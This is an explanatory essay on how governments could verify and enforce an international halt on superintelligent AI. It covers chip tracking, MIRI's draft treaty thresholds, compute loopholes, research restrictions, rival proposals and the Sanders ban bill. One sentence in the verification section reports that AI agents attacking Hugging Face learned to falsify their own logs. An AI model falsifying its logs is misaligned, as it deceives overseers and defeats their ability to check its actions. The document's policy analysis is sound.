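In 2026, AI companies paused for a few weeks at a time and then resumed. Governments could order a longer stop, but if they could not check compliance, the order would hold back only those who chose to obey. Proposals for enforcing a halt therefore begin with computer chips, which inspectors can count.

### Few makers and conspicuous sites

AI chips are easier to track than AI research. A new algorithm fits on a memory stick, and nobody outside a building can tell what the researchers inside are working on, but training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, and very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary by MIRI's technical governance team. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced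 processors, and probably only two or three plants can make the kind that most AI chips need. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. China is developing its own supply chain, but the team thinks a secret one would be hard to build.

Large data centres are also hard to hide. Nvidia's H100 chip, which the team uses as its unit of measurement, draws 700 watts. A site with 100,000 of them needs 70 megawatts before cooling, so it has large power lines and gives off heat that satellites can detect. The team thinks intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips. It is unsure about sites with 1,000, which draw no more power than many ordinary factories, and expects the search to become quite difficult below 100.

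*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which shares an author with the draft treaty, is less optimistic about finding rogue data centres and recommends tracking the chips themselves. Governments could follow new chips from the factory and use sales records to trace older ones. But the records have large gaps. MIRI's team estimates that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

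### What the draft treaty would require

Every member country would promise not to develop ASI, which Article II defines as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, and a technical body under the council would coordinate inspections.

Nobody can safely test for that ability, or reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Article IV therefore relies on compute thresholds, which are legal limits on the number of calculations that go into training a model:

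| Calculations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developers submit their code and data, use only approved methods, and need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Above 10²³, for further training of a model that predates the treaty | Prohibited |

The upper limit is deliberately low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, and by mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models that exceeded the limit. The technical body could make exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as medicine and self-driving cars.

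Under Article V, anyone with more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them at a registered site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Owners would still own their chips and could use them remotely. Each country would have 120 days to register its chips and would then update the list at least every 90 days. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified that they had been destroyed.

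Article VI extends the monitoring to chip factories and forbids sales to countries outside the treaty. The Executive Council could also limit yearly production, so that no country could stockpile chips, leave the treaty and rush to build ASI. Under Article VII, inspectors would use cameras, power meters and reruns of declared work to check that registered chips were running existing models or doing other permitted jobs. If they could not tell what a site was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

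Articles VIII and IX restrict research, and Article X deals with suspected cheating. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. Members would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

The Executive Council must approve each of these inspections by consensus, which is a serious weakness. As long as the Council has only two members, either could veto an inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had broken the treaty. The other would then have to rely on its own spies, although a veto would itself be grounds for suspicion.

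### How long a violation might go unseen

Anyone secretly training a model in breach of the treaty would have to stay hidden for at least as long as the training takes. The team assumes that an H100 chip does about 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, so a run of N calculations on n chips takes N/(n × 10¹⁵) seconds. The last column shows how soon after the treaty took effect the team would want governments to register clusters of each size.

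| H100s | Time for 10²⁴ | Time for 10²⁶ | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Year 2 |

Except for the largest clusters, each target falls just before the cluster could finish a prohibited run. This schedule is demanding because small clusters are the hardest to find.

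Missing a few secret clusters might not matter at first. By 2025, developers had trained models with more than 10²⁶ calculations without producing ASI, so present methods would presumably need more than that. A secret cluster of 1,000 chips would have to run for over three years just to reach 10²⁶, during which any of its engineers, electricians or suppliers might reveal it, although the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed secret for a long time.

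A cheat could also divide the work among many small sites. A hundred sites with 16 chips each could in theory reach 10²⁴ operations in about a week, or five weeks if slow connections between the sites wasted 80% of their computing power. This would be illegal, because the treaty would count chips that worked together as a single cluster, but inspectors would have to find a hundred places that each looked like a small server room. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that developers are getting better at this kind of training, which makes inspections for hidden clusters less useful. Whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still expose the scheme.

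### What inspectors can check now

Governments could already do much of the monitoring at large sites. They could compare satellite and infrared images with the list of registered data centres, question companies that supply specialised parts, and install cameras to show whether anyone had removed chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also suggests adapting the International Atomic Energy Agency's checks of building designs to look for hidden rooms. MIRI's team considers sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter, because a smelter's power supply would be good cover for a data centre.

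It is harder to find out what a chip is doing. With the methods of 2025, training a model required much faster connections between chips than running one, so inspectors could install slow cables that would let a site run existing models but not train new ones. Reinforcement learning has made this less reliable, because the model spends much of its training attempting problems, which looks like ordinary use.

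Chips with a built-in way to verify their use would reduce the need for on-site inspectors. MIRI's team cites a 2024 estimate that engineers would need two to five years to develop a version that a government could not secretly defeat. The team has not seen significant progress since then, but it hopes that engineers could adapt existing chips in a year or two once the technology was ready. Current chips have some security features, but a determined state could probably bypass them, and an owner could refuse to install tracking software.

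Verification may also get harder as AI improves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that withstand highly capable AI systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had already learned to falsify their own logs.

One of the draft's assumptions is already out of date. In August 2025, MIRI's team thought that existing models were not obviously capable of doing much to advance AI research, so inspectors could focus on the training of new ones. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI relied heavily on AI agents in their own research. A registered data centre running only existing models could therefore be used for a lot of forbidden research. Inspectors would have to check what the models were working on, and the team expects such controls to be more invasive and perhaps impossible to make reliable.

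### Why a fixed threshold leaks

Better algorithms weaken a compute threshold even if everyone obeys it. If the calculations needed for a given level of ability fall by a factor of a each year, a run that takes C₀ calculations today will take

C(t) = C₀/aᵗ

after t years. At a threefold yearly improvement, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would take about 4 × 10²³ in five years, and anyone could then train it below the treaty's limit.

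| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Calculations needed in five years | Time until the run fits under 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 4 × 10²⁵ | 25 years |
| 1.5 times | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 11 years |
| 3 times | 4 × 10²³ | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 × 10²² | 2.6 years |

The rule about small clusters would fail too. Sixteen H100s would need 200 years to do 10²⁶ calculations but only about ten months to do 4 × 10²³, so within five years a developer could train the same model on equipment that nobody had to register.

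Governments could lower the limits as algorithms improved. Under the draft, the head of the technical body could lower them immediately for 30 days, after which the Executive Council would have to agree. But if algorithms improved threefold each year, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall below a single H100 in about two and a half years. Governments would then have to monitor individual machines and, before long, ordinary home computers. MIRI's team doubts that they could do this and thinks it would be wrong to try.

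Better algorithms have also weakened the draft's own limits. According to the draft, it would be technically sufficient to prevent ASI if governments adopted it in 2025. If algorithms have improved threefold since then, equally strict limits would now be about 3 × 10²³ calculations and five chips.

The rate of three is an average, and progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the calculations needed about sevenfold, according to research that MIRI's team cites. But many improvements help mainly in very large training runs, so someone with a small cluster might gain much less than the formula implies. The formula also applies only to levels of ability that developers have already reached, and nobody knows whether a small run could reach a new one.

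For a halt to last decades, governments would have to nearly stop research on algorithms. Even if algorithms improved by a factor of 1.5 a year, instead of the present 3, a fixed limit would last only about eleven years.

### The cost of restricting research

MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, that lets developers train on scattered chips, or that improves AI chips. Officials would monitor the less dangerous projects and ban the rest. Member countries could not allow anyone to fund, publish or teach the banned work. MIRI admits that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but sees no other way to keep the treaty's limits on computing power from failing.

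They think enforcement is feasible because few people do this work. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. If the essential group is that small, a law could slow progress a lot despite some violations, because most researchers want legal jobs and need large computers. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and millions have basic technical knowledge, so officials could not watch everyone who might have an important idea.

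The boundary would also be hard to draw. The draft exempts research on particular applications, such as finding new medicines. But a chemist who discovered a faster way to train a model of proteins might also have discovered a faster way to train a language model. If so, the chemist would have to report it to the government instead of publishing it. Some researchers would probably leave neighbouring fields rather than risk prosecution.

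In the United States, a ban on publishing could conflict with the constitutional right to free speech. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979, the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

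Alignment researchers would also be worse off, because they often need to know how the newest methods work to find out what could go wrong. Outsiders need the same knowledge to judge a developer's safety claims.

### Small methods and public models

Limits on chips would do little to stop AI that needed very few of them. Today's models need far more data than a person does to learn the same thing, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist. MIRI's team concedes that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop such a method, and that the treaty would fail if they did. Interviews and informants might reveal their project, but satellites would not. This danger would exist without a treaty too, and a treaty might reduce it by discouraging people from looking for such methods. But because of this danger, no inspection system can guarantee that a halt will hold.

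Models whose weights are already public are a more immediate problem. Anyone can download the weights and keep a copy, so no government could recall them. The draft lets people use these models but tries to prevent large amounts of further training by setting a separate limit of 10²³ calculations. But 16 H100s could reach that limit in about 73 days, so a small company could break it without owning enough chips to have to register. Every powerful model whose weights are released before a treaty takes effect gives future violators a better starting point.

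### A ten-year delay

AI Futures Project proposes a less restrictive agreement in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario from July 2026. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments make a deal that each can verify, and ASI arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project recommends this outcome but does not predict it.

MIRI's treaty has no end date and might last for decades. Plan A is meant to gain ten years, and according to one participant in the online discussion of it, Plan A expects the deal to break down eventually. Its priority is to get alignment research further ahead before then.

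The two plans also slow different things. MIRI's team would cap training runs and stop research on algorithms. In Plan A, governments slow progress on algorithms but let computing power grow, so most progress comes from larger data centres. This helps inspectors, because AI then advances mainly where they can see it. But if the deal collapsed after several years, both countries would have far more chips than when it began, and could advance very quickly.

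Plan A would require AI research to be public, whereas MIRI's team wants secure channels for reporting and containing dangerous discoveries. Openness would make it harder for either government to gain a secret lead, but it would give any efficient new method to everyone in the world. One critic in the discussion, who admitted to only skimming the plan, wants to limit advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearances and punish those who share it. The plan's defenders answered that such rules would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

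Another participant raised the problem of secret development. Suppose American and Chinese officials watched each other's laboratories, and someone discovered how to build ASI with very little computing power. Both governments would know the method, and either could use it without the other noticing. The agreement to halt would then survive only if each government was too afraid of ASI to build it even in secret, which requires far more fear than agreeing to a halt that inspectors can check.

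Supporters of the project disagree about how much to slow down. One prefers heavily restricting the chip supply while letting algorithms improve, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The authors also describe a stricter alternative, Plan S, and say it might be even better than Plan A.

### What to do about those who refuse

A treaty between America and China would not be enough by itself. MIRI's team estimates that if America stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but nobody else did, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

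MIRI's draft treaty would bar members from selling AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the treaty. If a country tried to build ASI anyway, Article XII would let any member respond with sanctions and then, as a last resort, with cyberattacks, seizure of chips or military strikes on data centres. The attacking member would have to state publicly what would make it stop, and it could not annex territory. Other members would agree not to retaliate.

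A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. It is hard to imagine America or China doing so. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions. MIRI's team mentions a stronger guarantee, which would let each superpower permanently shut down the other's chips remotely. Few governments would accept that, since a hostile partner or a hacker could use this to cripple their economies.

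Some strategists would rely on threats instead of a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that rivals could deter each other from seeking dominance through AI because each could sabotage the other's projects, first with cyberattacks and, if those failed, by bombing data centres. This would not require trust, and a country might hesitate to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on something its rival could destroy. But deterrence works only if both sides know which act will trigger an attack, and AI improves gradually, with no obvious line to cross. Developers could also spread their work over many sites or put it underground. Even successful sabotage may only delay a project. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed many of Iran's nuclear centrifuges around 2010, yet Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Above all, an attack on American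 or Chinese territory could start a nuclear war. The threat is more believable against a small country, but the superpowers would also have gentler ways to put pressure on it.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The best-known attempt to write a halt into national law is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. It would permanently ban ASI and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* calls "the corporate death penalty".

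Their summary defines ASI as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. The first part would also cover AGI. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill itself applies to a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability. This is still a much lower bar than Genewein and colleagues' requirement that ASI outperform tens of thousands of experts.

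The bill also bans AI with any of six "precursor" traits, defined as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. These include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The sponsors said in September that current models could do both. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) concludes that the bill would therefore outlaw the leading companies' present models. It also objects that the bill punishes reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, and bans systems for what they might do rather than for harm they have done.

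The last objection is weak if ASI could kill everyone, since a law that applied only after the harm would come too late. The vague wording is a more serious fault, because "could lead to" might describe almost any advance in AI, and a ban on possessing these systems might apply to anyone who had downloaded one.

A developer can tell before training whether a model will exceed a compute threshold, but may discover that it has a forbidden ability only after building it. A ban on certain traits, however, does not weaken as algorithms improve, because it applies regardless of how much compute was used to train the model. Lawmakers could combine the two by using a compute threshold to decide which projects need a licence and tests of ability to decide which models developers must shut down.

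Cappelletti reports that the bill faces "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules, and that President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. Some employees of leading AI companies support it, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. The politics of AI also cross party lines. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon both oppose data centres.

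Even if the bill passed, American law would not stop foreign developers. The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls against ASI elsewhere, but the domestic ban would take effect even if other countries had not joined.

Reason reports that in November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thought might win some Republican support. It would leave more of the industry alone, but it would be harder to enforce than a limit on large training runs, because a company can use AI to improve AI inside data centres it already runs for customers. Inspectors would need access to the company's internal work, as they would under the law Amodei has proposed. Congress would also have to decide how much help from AI is too much. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that some of what Casar wants to ban is already happening.
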